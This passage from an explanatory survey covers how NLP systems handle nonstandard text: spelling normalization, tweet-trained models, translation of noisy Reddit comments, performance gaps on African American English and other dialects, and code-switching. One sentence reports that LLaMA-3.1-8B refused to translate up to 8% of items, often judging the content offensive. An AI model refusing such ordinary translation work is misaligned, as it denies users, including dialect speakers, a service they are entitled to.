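Another popular explanation was Twitter's length limit, then 140 characters. If the limit made people shorten words, short forms should appear mostly in tweets that are close to it. Eisenstein checked this on a million tweets and found the reverse. Tweets containing "about" averaged 88.9 characters, while those containing "bout" averaged 74.5. For "with" and "wit", the averages were 87.9 and 78.8. The limit may still have helped make short forms a habit, as he acknowledged, and "u" is quicker to type than "you". But neither the limit nor typing speed explains why people with that habit would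 use short forms in some messages and not others.

Many of these spellings convey meaning that the standard ones can't. Samuel Brody and Nicholas Diakopoulos found that lengthened words such as "sooo" tend to signal opinion and feeling. In "yea she dnt like me lol", the "lol" makes the statement less serious, much as a smile would. "Finna" reflects how some speakers pronounce "fixing to", meaning "about to", and using it also signals a connection with those speakers, which Eisenstein called identity work. Spellings that don't come from speech can do this too. The abbreviation "ctfu" began in writing and became strongly associated with particular places and groups.

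One of Eisenstein's examples is a tweet by the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal: "dats why pluto is pluto it can neva b a star". Eisenstein assumed that O'Neal could have written "that's why", and argued that the standard version would have sounded like a lecture. This is one reader's interpretation of one tweet, but it shows why a model has to both recover "that's" from "dats" and detect that the writer is being playful.

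### Rewriting the text in standard spelling

Lexical normalization deals only with the first of these. A program rewrites irregular spellings before another program processes the text. Researchers developed the method partly through competitions, including one on English tweets at W-NUT 2015, a workshop on noisy user-generated text. van der Goot, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *MultiLexNorm*, combined the English data from that competition with data in 11 other languages and language pairs. One of their English examples is:

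Input: u hve to let ppl decide what dey want to do

Output: you have to let people decide what they want to do

The program works word by word. It may split one word into several or join several into one, but it is not allowed to add or delete words. Under the rules, it leaves hashtags, usernames and interjections such as "hahaha" unchanged.

Plain accuracy is a poor score for this task because most words need no change. In the English data only 6.9% do, so a program that copied its input would be 93.1% accurate. van der Goot and colleagues therefore used the error reduction rate:

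ERR = (accuracy − share of words needing no change) / (100% − share of words needing no change)

ERR is 0% for a program that copies its input unchanged and 100% for a perfect program. With the English figures, an accuracy of 98.3% gives an ERR of about 75%. A negative ERR means the program introduced more errors than it fixed.

The winning entry averaged 67.3% across the 12 datasets, compared with 53.6% for the second-placed team, and scored 75.6% on English. A lookup table that replaced each word with its most common correction in the training data averaged 38.4% and beat eight of the 18 entries, so much of the task evidently consists of knowing common abbreviations. The winner was built on ByT5, a pretrained model that processes text as bytes instead of subword pieces. That may have helped, but the team also trained it on artificially damaged Wikipedia text and found that this helped a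 lot.

Normalizing the spelling only slightly helped programs that used the corrected text. The winning system's output improved part-of-speech tagging by at most 1.54 points and syntactic parsing by at most 1.72 points.

Eisenstein complained that normalization did both too little and too much. An influential set of English examples left "imma" (I'm going to) and "wtf" unchanged because they had no one-word equivalents. He also asked what a program should do with "bro" in "ya ur website suxx bro", a tweet by the comedian Sarah Silverman. Changing it to "brother" could suggest that she is addressing a sibling or a monk. It also removes the joke, since she is imitating the kind of person who ends sentences with "bro".

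Normalization causes similar losses in the *MultiLexNorm* data. A German writer's "ogäj isch hätts auch dwiddern könn" becomes "Okay ich hätte es auch twittern können", roughly "okay, I could have tweeted it too". The original spelling appears to imitate a regional accent, which the normalized version removes. In a Spanish example, "sii peroo veen yaa" becomes "sí pero ven ya" ("yes but come now"), without the drawn-out vowels that made it sound insistent. Neither loss matters for a program that only needs to find the verb, but the missing vowels might matter for one that detects the writer's mood.

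Normalization also has no single standard. Eisenstein asked whether "flvr" should become "flavor" or "flavour". In the studies that van der Goot and colleagues collected, annotators' agreement on whether a word needed changing ranged from 0.59 to 0.91, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. When they agreed that a word needed changing, they usually agreed on the replacement. The first MultiLexNorm competition covered mostly Indo-European languages, and the call for the second, at a 2025 workshop, added Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian.

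### Training on tweets

The alternative is domain adaptation, which leaves the text unchanged and trains the model on the kind of text it will process. Eisenstein, who had worked on a part-of-speech tagger for Twitter, doubted that Twitter was a single domain. It carried both official statements from the British monarchy and running jokes, in dozens of languages. Adapting a model to the typical tweet would raise its average accuracy, but it would still handle many writers' tweets poorly.

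Eisenstein also argued that social-media language keeps changing. He measured the share of two-word sequences in one sample of tweets that were missing from another. It was 24.4% for samples a month apart and rose to a maximum of 25.2% at longer gaps. He concluded that any fixed system would get worse over time. The increase is clear but small. Samples from different hours of the day diverged by about as much, from 24.2% at a gap of one hour to 25.1%, so the mix of people and topics seems to matter at least as much as a year or two of change.

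Seven years later, Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) tested adaptation on a much larger scale in *BERTweet*. Their model, also called BERTweet, has the same design as the smaller version of BERT but was pretrained only on tweets. The training data were 845 million tweets from 2012 to 2019 and another 5 million about COVID-19, according to *Not-NUTs at W-NUT 2020 Task 2* (2020), which used the model to find informative tweets about the pandemic. BERTweet did better than two general-purpose models, RoBERTa-base and XLM-R-base, at labelling parts of speech, finding names and classifying tweets.

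Language on Twitter was therefore consistent enough for training on it to help. Eisenstein's own counts had suggested this, since tweets resembled other tweets far more than they did news. His concern about the writers left out still applies, because the average score on tweets could rise without any improvement for some of those writers.

The result also doesn't isolate what the model learned about spelling. Tweets have their own topics, celebrities, hashtags and sentence lengths as well as their own spellings, and a model pretrained on 850 million of them learns all of these together.

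### Is it the spelling or the subject?

Eisenstein's counts give a rough idea of how much tweets differ from news in ways other than spelling. He looked for two-word sequences that never occurred in the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text from 1989.

| Text | Two-word sequences missing from the news text |
|---|---|
| Random tweets | 63.9% |
| *Infinite Jest*, a 1996 novel by David Foster Wallace | 55.5% |
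| Comments on political blogs | 48.4% |
| Political blog posts | 48.0% |

In the table, *Infinite Jest*, a professionally published novel, was well over half as far from news as Twitter was. Blog comments were hardly any further from news than blog posts, though people presumably write comments with less care. *Infinite Jest* is not a typical novel, and an unfamiliar pair of words need not cause an error. Still, these comparisons suggest that spelling is unlikely to explain the whole fall in accuracy between the *Wall Street Journal* and Twitter.

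Question answering raises the same difficulty. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) measures models' scores on new test sets made from news stories, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. It considers possible predictors of the drops in score, including answer category, the reasoning a question requires, and differences in sentence structure. All of these could vary with the source of the text even if everyone spelled perfectly.

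The news stories are edited, so irregular spelling is an unlikely cause of a drop on them. Reddit posts and Amazon reviews change the subject, style and spelling all at once. Any extra drop on a camera review, compared with the news stories, could come from the typos, the camera vocabulary, or the way reviewers wander between complaints. Separating these causes would require comparing each text with a copy in which only the spelling is corrected.

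### Translating Reddit comments

Translation research has used both unmatched and matched tests. *MTNT* (Michel and Neubig, 2018) introduced the first well-known test of translation on naturally noisy text, using Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese. Michel and Neubig illustrated the problem with their own sentence, "#nlproc is actualy f\*ing hARD tbh". Google Translate's French version meant roughly that the hashtag was "in the process of" doing something obscene and hard, and ended with the meaningless letters "hb".

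Michel and Neubig identified noisy Reddit comments by comparing them with the cleaner text used to train translation systems. They kept English, French and Japanese comments containing a line that a simple language model, trained on the clean text, rated less probable than 99% of clean sentences. English and French comments also had to contain at least one word that never appeared in the clean text. They then discarded extreme cases, such as pictures made of punctuation marks, and paid professionals to translate a random selection. The test sets have about 1,000 items for each of four directions: English to French, French to English, English to Japanese and Japanese to English.

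The English comments had 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words, about ten times the rate in a standard news test set but far below the rates in most of the typo experiments described earlier. Michel and Neubig reported that standard systems failed badly on many of the noisy features, even after some extra training on Reddit comments. However, their filter would also catch a correctly spelled comment about an obscure video game, because its words would be as improbable as misspelled ones. GPT-3.5 scored best on these comments in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024), but the paper points out that the comments have no cleaned version to compare with.

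*RoCS-MT* (Bawden and Sagot, 2023) pairs 1,922 English sentences from Reddit comments with normalized versions. Bawden and Sagot searched for spellings such as "ppl", "gr8" and "alot" and picked out passages with interesting irregularities by hand. Bawden, a native speaker, wrote the normalized versions, changing "btw I wud prefer them rlly quick" to "By the way, I would prefer them really quick." Professional translators translated the normalized sentences into French, German, Czech, Ukrainian and Russian. Researchers can therefore compare how well a model translates the same sentence in its original and normalized forms.

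Bawden and Sagot ran the systems from a 2023 translation competition on both versions. The scores below are from COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the source and a human translation, and was trained to agree with human judgements. Higher scores are better. ONLINE-W and ONLINE-M are anonymized online translation services, and NLLB is an open model that covers many languages.

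| System | Czech, normalized | Czech, original | German, normalized | German, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.857 | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.837 |
| ONLINE-W | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.892 | 0.809 |
| NLLB | 0.839 | 0.791 | 0.837 | 0.783 |
| ONLINE-M | 0.838 | 0.720 | 0.847 | 0.714 |

ONLINE-W did better than GPT-4 on the normalized sentences but worse on the originals, and the same was true for Russian and Ukrainian. The system with the largest drop in Czech, 0.146, scored 0.840 on the normalized text, almost the same as NLLB.

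These averages understate how much trouble systems have with the hardest words, because most of the differences between the two versions are in punctuation and capital letters. Only 268 of the sentences contain a spelling based on sound, like "wot" for "what". On those sentences, GPT-4 scored 0.798 in Czech and ONLINE-W 0.663. Systems also did better with familiar spellings. Several could translate "tho" but had more trouble with "tmro", a much rarer spelling of "tomorrow".

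Bawden and Sagot caution that GPT-4, which has the lead, may have seen the test sentences in training, because they come from public Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Seeing the raw English, even without the translations, would have made the odd spellings more familiar. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that works out new spellings from one that has already seen most of them.

### Should the translation be informal too?

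One sentence in *RoCS-MT* contains the words "politics used to be moooorrreeee poollliitte". Most systems copied "moooorrreeee" into their German output. GPT-4 wrote "viiiieeeel", a stretched form of the German word "viel" ("much"), but translated "poollliitte" with an ordinary German word. Bawden and Sagot's reference translations use standard spelling throughout, so a metric that compares wording with them could score GPT-4 lower for reproducing the stretched spelling.

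*When the Gold Standard Isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) compares the instructions given to human translators for four datasets of user-written text. All four told translators to correct spelling and grammar, but they differed on stretched words like "gooooaaaalllll". *RoCS-MT* told translators to use the normal spelling, while the other three told them to use a stretched word in the target language. Even a perfect translation system therefore couldn't reliably match the expected translations of such words without being told which dataset's instructions to follow.

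Nishimwe and colleagues measured how much this matters with six open models of seven to nine billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. They prompted each model to translate, either with a plain request or with one dataset's instructions added. On *RoCS-MT*, Gemma-2-9B had a COMET score (here as a percentage) of 76.4 with the plain request, 76.6 with the matching instructions, and 74.5 with the instructions of the dataset that preserves the most irregularities. The plain request did well because the model tended to standardize even without instructions.

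On a set of French posts called MMTC, the matching instructions raised Gemma's score from 77.8 to 86.6, probably because many of the posts begin with a list of usernames, which Gemma left out unless told to copy them. Formatting differences like this can lower a benchmark score and be mistaken for poor robustness. Refusals can lower a score too. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused to translate up to 8% of the items in some conditions, often because it classified the content as offensive.

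Human judgments broadly agreed with the metric. Annotators compared translations made with and without the matching instructions, for 50 sentences from each of two datasets. On the dataset that preserves the most irregularities, they preferred the version with instructions for 38% of sentences and the plain version for 12%, and rated the rest as ties. But asking for informality could also introduce errors. Gemma once produced "rn now", which means "right now now", and Qwen-2.5-7B sometimes invented words or wrote ungrammatical sentences. The instructions didn't help Gemma interpret spellings it had previously misunderstood.

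COMET-Kiwi, a version of COMET that uses only the source and the translation, without a human reference, still tended to give lower scores to less standard output, even when the models had been instructed to produce it. A developer who relied on this metric would be more likely to choose models that standardize the text.

Models lose tone with Chinese as well as with European languages. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) covers translation between Chinese and five foreign languages, with more than 10,000 samples. On its short social-media snippets, models often failed to keep the tone and style of the original, particularly when the writer was emotional.

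## How much worse do models perform on African American English and other dialects?

The gap depends on the task, the dialect and how researchers obtained the dialect text. When AAE speakers rewrote reasoning problems in their dialect, models from 2024 and earlier scored about 7 percentage points lower on average than on the originals. GPT-5.5 scored about 3 points lower in a 2026 test. When a program inserted dialect grammar into reading questions, RoBERTa, a 2019 model, scored less than a point lower for one dialect of English and 13 points lower for another.

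### How misreading a rule changes the meaning

Habitual "be" is one of many rules that distinguish AAE from Mainstream American English (MAE), the variety that most American schools, publishers and test sets use. The table's examples come from De Timmerman and colleagues and from *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The last column gives a mistake that someone who knew only MAE might make.

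| Rule | Example | Meaning | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | he be walking to school | He regularly walks to school | He is walking there now |
| Copula absence: no form of "to be" | she fun | She is fun | An unfinished sentence |
| Negative concord: several negative words, one negation | He don't have no camera | He doesn't have a camera | He does have a camera |
| Negative inversion | Can't nobody hear you | Nobody can hear you | A question |
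| Remote "been" | He been ate | He ate a long time ago | He has been eaten |
| Possessive without "'s" | Rolanda bed | Rolanda's bed | A type of bed |

AAE speakers can generally leave out "is" or "are" only where MAE would allow a contraction. "She's fun" can become "she fun", but "I know who she is" must keep its "is" because MAE doesn't allow "I know who she's".

Speakers also don't use these features in every sentence. De Timmerman and colleagues looked for five of them in their 100 excerpts from interviews in which an African American interviewer talked with someone they knew well. Habitual "be" appeared in 14 of the 500 turns, and 37 excerpts contained none of the five.

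Some models can identify the rules when asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, reached an F1 of 0.91 on these excerpts when it reasoned before answering, but at most 0.69 when it didn't. GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.65. Without reasoning, the models found most of the features but also reported many that weren't there. With the basic prompt, fewer than a quarter of the missing "-s" endings they reported (as in "when he come down here") were real. The linguist who supplied the correct answers was not an AAE speaker. Labelling a rule is easier than relying on it while solving a problem, so these scores don't show how well the models would answer questions in AAE.

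### Finding AAE on Twitter

Researchers need a lot of text to study written AAE, but tweets aren't labeled by dialect. Earlier projects searched for typical AAE words, which finds only the kind of AAE the searcher already has in mind. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) started from location instead and built TwitterAAE, a collection that many later studies have used.

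They began with 59.2 million tweets with attached coordinates, sent in 2013 by 2.8 million users in the United States. For each tweet, they looked up the census block group it was sent from, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and recorded what share of its residents were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. They then averaged these shares over all of a user's tweets to give each user a demographic profile.

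A statistical model then learned four vocabularies, one for each group, by repeatedly assigning every word in every tweet to one of them. The chance of assigning word w to vocabulary k was roughly proportional to

(how common w is in vocabulary k) × (number of other words in the tweet assigned to k + 10 × user's neighbourhood share for group k)

The neighbourhood therefore counted for as much as ten words of text, slightly more than the average tweet's nine or so. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood could still end up outside the African American vocabulary if its words were more typical of another group. The vocabularies did not match the groups exactly. The "Asian" one, for example, contained many foreign words, including Spanish ones.

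Finally, Blodgett and colleagues kept the users who drew at least 80% of their words from the African American vocabulary and less than 5% from the Hispanic and Asian vocabularies combined. These users had sent 830,000 tweets. The same procedure for the white vocabulary produced a comparison set of 7.3 million tweets.

The first set contains a lot of AAE. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent as in the comparison set, and "gon" for the future ("then she gon be single") was about 14 times as frequent. Of 31 spellings that earlier research had linked to AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were more typical of the African American vocabulary than of the others.

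Language software of the time did worse on the AAE set. langid.py, a popular language identification program, classified 13.2% of the AAE tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the comparison set. Twitter's own system had a similar disparity. Blodgett and colleagues read 300 of the tweets that these systems had labeled non-English and found only three that were clearly in another language. An analyst who removed "non-English" posts before measuring public opinion would therefore have discarded a larger share of the AAE posts. Blodgett and colleagues easily fixed this problem by combining langid.py with their own vocabularies, which raised the share of tweets with strong African American vocabulary recognized as English from 80.1% to 99.5%.

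They also tested two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical relations in a sentence, such as which noun is the subject. On 100 tweets from each set, SyntaxNet found 80.4% of the relations they checked in the comparison set and 64.0% in the AAE set. Stanford's CoreNLP found 71.0% and 50.0%.

These gaps come from an unmatched comparison, and grammar is only one possible cause. Unfamiliar spelling probably accounts for some of the difference, since 79% of the words most typical of the African American vocabulary were missing from a very large dictionary, compared with 58% of those most typical of the white vocabulary.

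A tweet's location also can't establish who wrote it. Blodgett and colleagues called the census figures a "rough proxy" for the author and the neighbourhood. A white resident of a mostly Black area gets the same profile as the neighbours, many African Americans don't speak AAE, and some AAE speakers aren't African American. Selecting by vocabulary as well makes the text more likely to be AAE, but leaves out AAE speakers who tweet mostly in standard spelling. The gaps therefore apply to users whose writing is strongly distinctive, and would probably be smaller for Black Twitter users in general. Later work has not always kept to these limits. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, for example, describes its TwitterAAE sample as tweets by native AAE speakers.

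### Converting a sentence by rule

Tweets can't show how much of a gap comes from dialect alone, because they have no MAE version to compare them with. The VALUE project instead started with existing MAE test questions and used a program to insert AAE grammar. Ziems and colleagues used published descriptions of AAE to write rules for 11 groups of features, not including habitual "be", and added a dictionary of word substitutions.

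Take the invented sentence "My brother doesn't have a camera." The program would convert it roughly as follows:

1. A parser finds the verb "have", the negation attached to it and the object "a camera".
2. The negative-concord rule checks that the object is indefinite and isn't a name. It passes, so "a camera" becomes "no camera". "The camera" would have stayed as it was.
3. The rule for verb endings changes "does" to "do", which gives "My brother don't have no camera." (Another rule can put "ain't" in place of "doesn't".)
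4. The program looks up each word in the dictionary and picks one of the listed substitutes at random. The published sample lists "homeboy" for "brother", which would give "My homeboy don't have no camera."

The grammar steps preserve the meaning, but the last step, which introduces "homeboy", may not, because a homeboy is usually a friend. Ziems and colleagues extracted the dictionary of substitutions from TwitterAAE automatically, which left 1,988 pairs after they removed bad ones by hand. The sample also lists "def", normally short for "definitely", as a substitute for "probably". Ziems and colleagues noted a sentence about a church in which "right" had become "rite". If a substitution like these changes a model's answer, the new answer may be correct for the new sentence.

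AAE speakers in Atlanta helped design a check that covered the grammar rules but not the dictionary. Three speakers judged each of 2,556 converted sentences. Depending on the rule, at least two of the three accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, but all three accepted only 58% to 85%. Many of the errors came from applying a rule too widely. For example, the program could remove the "'s" from the brand name Reese's Pieces, or turn "has not been solved" into "done not been solved".

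Ziems and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa on ordinary MAE training data and tested it. Its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.4% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, from 92.8% to 91.4% on deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and from 83.6% to 82.8% on MNLI, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy rose slightly on RTE, a small test of the same kind. On a smaller set of items that speakers had approved or rewritten, scores on the first three tasks were another 0.2 to 0.7 points lower. Adding converted text to the training data recovered about half of the loss on this set for the first two tasks and about four-fifths for MNLI.

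Some dialect rules have larger effects than the small average drops suggest. On MNLI statements that RoBERTa had classified correctly, adding a second negative (negative concord) made 6.9% of the answers wrong, while changing verb endings made 2.9% wrong. In one item, the first statement says that each state is different, and the second says that you can cross a state "and not see no resemblance". Before the second negative was added, RoBERTa correctly judged that neither statement followed from or contradicted the other. Afterward, it answered that they contradicted each other, as they might if "not see no resemblance" meant seeing one.

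The 2.9% figure applies to verb endings that follow AAE rules. In *It's Morphin' Time!*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) changed word endings adversarially, so their test measures performance under worst-case noise. A large drop on that test would not show how a model handles the endings AAE speakers use.

### Fifty dialects of English

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) expands the program to cover 189 features from 50 dialects. The features come from an atlas in which linguists rated how common each one is in each variety of English. The program applies a feature wherever it can if the atlas lists it as obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if it is moderately common, and 30% of the time if it is rare.

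The main test was CoQA, in which a model reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it. The program converted only the questions, so the test resembles a dialect speaker asking about a text in standard English. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores, first with ordinary training and then after training on questions converted to the same dialect.

| Dialect of the questions | Ordinary training | Training on converted questions |
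|---|---|---|
| MAE | 81.8 | (not converted) |
| Chicano English | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Appalachian English | 79.1 | 81.8 |
| Urban AAE | 76.6 | 81.1 |
| Indian English | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | 68.8 | 80.2 |

Performance generally drops more for dialects where the program makes more changes. It altered only 22% of the questions for Chicano English, which is spoken in Hispanic communities in the United States. Singapore English has many more obligatory features that Mainstream American English lacks.

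Drops on other tasks were often larger. The largest model tested on turning questions into database queries got the right result for 75.6% of MAE questions and 66.9% of AAE ones. When a version of the translation model NLLB translated news into German, its BLEU score fell from 42.6 to 34.2 with AAE input and to 25.3 with Singapore English.

The right-hand column of the table shows a near-complete recovery, which may overstate the benefit because the same program produced both the training and test questions, and the model could have learned patterns specific to that program. Ziems and colleagues checked this with Indian English speakers, who corrected the converted questions or removed the errors. On the corrected questions, training on converted text raised the score from 77.7 to 80.5, a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 4.2 on the uncorrected ones. Training on a mixture of all the dialects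 also helped, but it lowered the score on MAE by 1.2 points.

The conversions into AAE have much weaker support, because only one of the 72 people who judged the rules spoke urban AAE. The judges came from ten dialect groups, and 29 of them spoke Chicano English. For each of the 92 rules with enough examples, at least 81% of the changes passed their review.

Researchers still use dialect conversion to test newer systems. *Lost in the Request* (2026) applies it to requests for AI agents that search and act on a user's email, and reports lower performance on all three benchmarks. Performance dropped even when the agent had retrieved the right messages, so failed searches don't fully explain the drop. The paper presents the test as a deliberate worst case because the conversion program inserted dialect features wherever it could.

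### Reasoning problems rewritten by AAE speakers

To create ReDial, Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to reword 1,216 problems in AAE (*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, 2024). The problems came from seven tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning, and writers with a computer science background handled the programming problems. The rewritten problems had to sound natural and keep every number and condition. Other AAE speakers then checked the wording, and people who didn't speak AAE checked that no information was missing.

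Lin and colleagues tested 13 models in late 2024. The average share of problems solved fell from 59.7% to 52.9% when the problems were in AAE. Every model did worse, and the drop was statistically significant for all but the smallest Llama model. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated the test on newer models after reformatting the problems, rewording the instructions and checking the answers. The table gives some results from both studies. "Step by step" means that the prompt asked the model to reason before answering, which o1 does anyway.

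| Model | Study | MAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Lin and colleagues | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | Lin and colleagues | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lin and colleagues | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| o1 | Lin and colleagues | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, step by step | Lin and colleagues | 75.9 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, step by step | Yang | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.5, step by step | Yang | 91.1 | 88.0 |
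| GPT-5.5 | Yang | 63.3 | 59.6 |

Planning problems account for about four-fifths of GPT-4o's net drop of nearly 12 points. On these 240 problems, which ask for the shortest time to finish a set of partly overlapping tasks, its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. With step-by-step prompting, its planning score in AAE was 66.2%. Much of the apparent trouble with the dialect therefore disappeared when GPT-4o worked through the problem, although it still scored about 4 points lower in AAE overall.

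Llama-3.1-70B lost a similar amount of accuracy on dialect in both studies, which suggests that Yang's changes to the test had little effect on the gap. If so, the gap for OpenAI's best reasoning set-up changed little between o1 (2.6 points) and GPT-5.5 (3.1 points). The latter gap is a net loss of about 37 problems out of 1,200. GPT-5.5 made 8.9 errors per 100 problems in MAE and 12.0 in AAE, so an AAE speaker would receive about a third more wrong answers than an MAE speaker.

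Lin and colleagues also examined the errors. In one programming problem, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, as a general remark rather than an instruction to use that name. They reported that double negatives caused trouble in logic problems, and that informal comparisons, such as "half as much as he be runnin'", caused trouble in mathematics.

Some of these rewritten problems might be harder for anyone to follow. The checks confirmed that the information was present, but having AAE speakers solve both versions would be a stronger test. If they did equally well on both, the whole drop would be due to the models.

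### Is dialect just another kind of noise?

AAE and text with typos are both less predictable to a model than edited MAE, which might explain why models do worse on both. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding typos and other random edits to the MAE problems until they were as hard for models to predict as the AAE versions. The larger models still did worse on the AAE versions.

Yang found the same contrast with nine smaller models. AAE lowered their accuracy by 3.1 points, while several kinds of character noise and translation into other languages each lowered it by 1.2 points or less. The noise figures are surprisingly low. One kind of noise deleted 15% of all characters, which would damage about half of all five-letter words, and Hu and colleagues found steep losses from much less damage. Yang's result agrees with Lin and colleagues' in direction, but the size of the contrast needs confirmation.

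The tokenizer also seems to matter less for dialect than for typos. AAE tweets took only about 0.07 more tokens per word than MAE versions of the same tweets. Yang then made nine models read the ReDial problems one character at a time, so that neither dialect benefited from familiar word pieces. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. This supports the idea that the gap comes mainly from what models have learned about how words go together, but it isn't conclusive because the models were still trained with their usual tokenizers.

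### Letting a model do the translation

Hiring writers to translate test items is slow and expensive, while a language model can translate thousands in a day. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o three examples of each dialect and had it translate items from 12 tests into AAE and into Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and colloquial Singapore English. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 translations, and average scores for faithfulness, fluency and formality were all at least 6 out of 7. Gupta and colleagues also discarded translations nearly identical to the original.

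*EnDive* tested five models, and most scores fell, by widely varying amounts. DeepSeek-v3, reasoning step by step, solved 90.3% of school mathematics problems in MAE, 84.1% in AAE and 77.2% in Chicano English. The 13-point drop in Chicano English contrasts with *Multi-VALUE*, where the dialect barely lowered RoBERTa's score. The two papers used different models and tasks, and they also selected items differently. *Multi-VALUE* kept the many questions that Chicano English grammar leaves unchanged, while *EnDive* dropped items that changed little. This filter makes the test harder, but also less representative of what a speaker would type.

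Some of the results probably reflect problems with the test. On questions about which person or thing a pronoun refers to, DeepSeek-v3 fell from about 88% to between 50% and 54% in all five dialects, which is close to guessing between two answers. Jamaican and Indian English share little grammar that would explain such similar drops, so the translations may have altered the pronouns or phrases that the questions depend on. On one programming test, the model scored 12 points higher in AAE than in MAE with step-by-step prompting, because its MAE score fell when it reasoned. Without that prompting, the two scores were almost equal.

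*DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) is the widest survey of dialect gaps in languages other than English. It combines existing datasets for ten tasks and 281 language varieties, and finds substantial gaps between standard and non-standard varieties, with larger gaps in some groups of related languages than in others. Because different teams built the datasets for different purposes, the results are better evidence that gaps are widespread across languages than of which dialects are hardest for models.

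### How well does synthetic text stand in for speakers?

The studies that compare synthetic dialect with speakers' own text disagree about whether the synthetic version understates or overstates the drop in performance. Lin and colleagues applied conversion rules like those in VALUE to the MAE problems in ReDial. Models did worse as AAE features became denser, but even the densest version hurt them less than the speakers' rewriting did. *Multi-VALUE* found the opposite for Indian English, where RoBERTa scored 76.1 on converted questions and 77.7 on those speakers had corrected.

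The two results are compatible because the speakers had different jobs. In *Multi-VALUE* they edited the program's output, so they could remove unnatural grammar but had little reason to add anything. The ReDial writers could rephrase the whole problem, and one turned an instruction to "encode the answer" into "wrap it up", which no grammar rule would produce. Lin and colleagues found that the five words that best distinguished the two versions included "up" and "in", neither of which is a recognized feature of AAE. Converted text therefore contains too much dialect grammar and too little of the phrasing that goes with it. It can overstate or understate the loss in performance, depending on which matters more for the task.

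Rule-based conversion remains the best way to find out which rule causes an error, because the program can insert one feature at a time. VALUE's result for negative concord depends on this control, which ReDial lacks because its writers changed many things at once. Translations by a model are less controlled than rule-based conversions and less authentic than text from speakers. They also reflect what the model has learned about the dialect. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, prompted three models to write in AAE and found stereotypes about African Americans in the results. A system tested on such text might do well because it has learned the same misconceptions as the translating model. High ratings from native speakers, like those for *EnDive*, make this less of a concern but cover only a small sample.

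Speakers' rewritings give the best available estimate of how much accuracy a model loses on a fixed set of problems. But someone paid to write in AAE may use more of its features than they would when asking a chatbot for help. The difference could be large, since more than a third of the excerpts from the interviews De Timmerman and colleagues studied had none of the five features. A user whose messages often contain no dialect grammar would see a smaller average loss than the one measured on ReDial.

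Tweets avoid this problem, but they rarely have a correct answer to score. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* therefore measures consistency, comparing six open models' sentiment labels for AAE tweets with their labels for MAE versions written by another model. The label changed for 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. Some changes may be due to the translation, and a changed label doesn't show which of the two was right. The same models also tended to prefer an MAE continuation of an AAE text to an AAE one. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Negative concord was the AAE feature in the tweets most strongly associated with this preference.

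## What happens when a text switches between languages?

Models usually lose some accuracy when a question mixes English with another language. In a 2026 test, GPT-4.1's score on factual questions fell from 40.1 to 36.8. But models often do better on a mixture than on text entirely in the other language. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from weaker knowledge of that language rather than from the switching.

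### How people combine two languages

Bilingual people switch both between sentences, as in "I missed the bus. Ahora tengo que caminar" ("Now I have to walk"), and within them. When a switch falls inside a sentence, the two grammars have to fit together. Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, give this example of Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English:

| Yeh | loan | ke liye | mujhe | kya | karna | padega? |
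|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this | loan | for | to me | what | to do | will be necessary |

It means "What do I have to do to get this loan?" Only the word "loan" is English. The sentence follows Hindi grammar, with "for" after its noun and the verb at the end. Linguists call Hindi the matrix language of this sentence and English the embedded language.

Linguists have proposed limits on where a switch can fall. Under Shana Poplack's equivalence constraint, people switch where the word orders of the two languages match. "Una casa white" would be unlikely, because the adjective follows the noun in Spanish but precedes it in English. Switches can also occur inside a word, as when a Spanish speaker in the United States says "parqueando" for "parking".

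Researchers often measure the amount of mixing with the code-mixing index. One version is

CMI = (N − M + P) / N

where N is the number of words, M is the number of words in the most frequent language, and P is the number of points at which the language changes. The loan sentence has eight words, seven of them Hindi, and two switches, so its index is (8 − 7 + 2) / 8 = 0.375. Other versions leave out P, which gives 0.125, so values from different papers may not be comparable. The index also doesn't record which language dominates, and that matters a good deal to models.

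### Hindi in Latin letters

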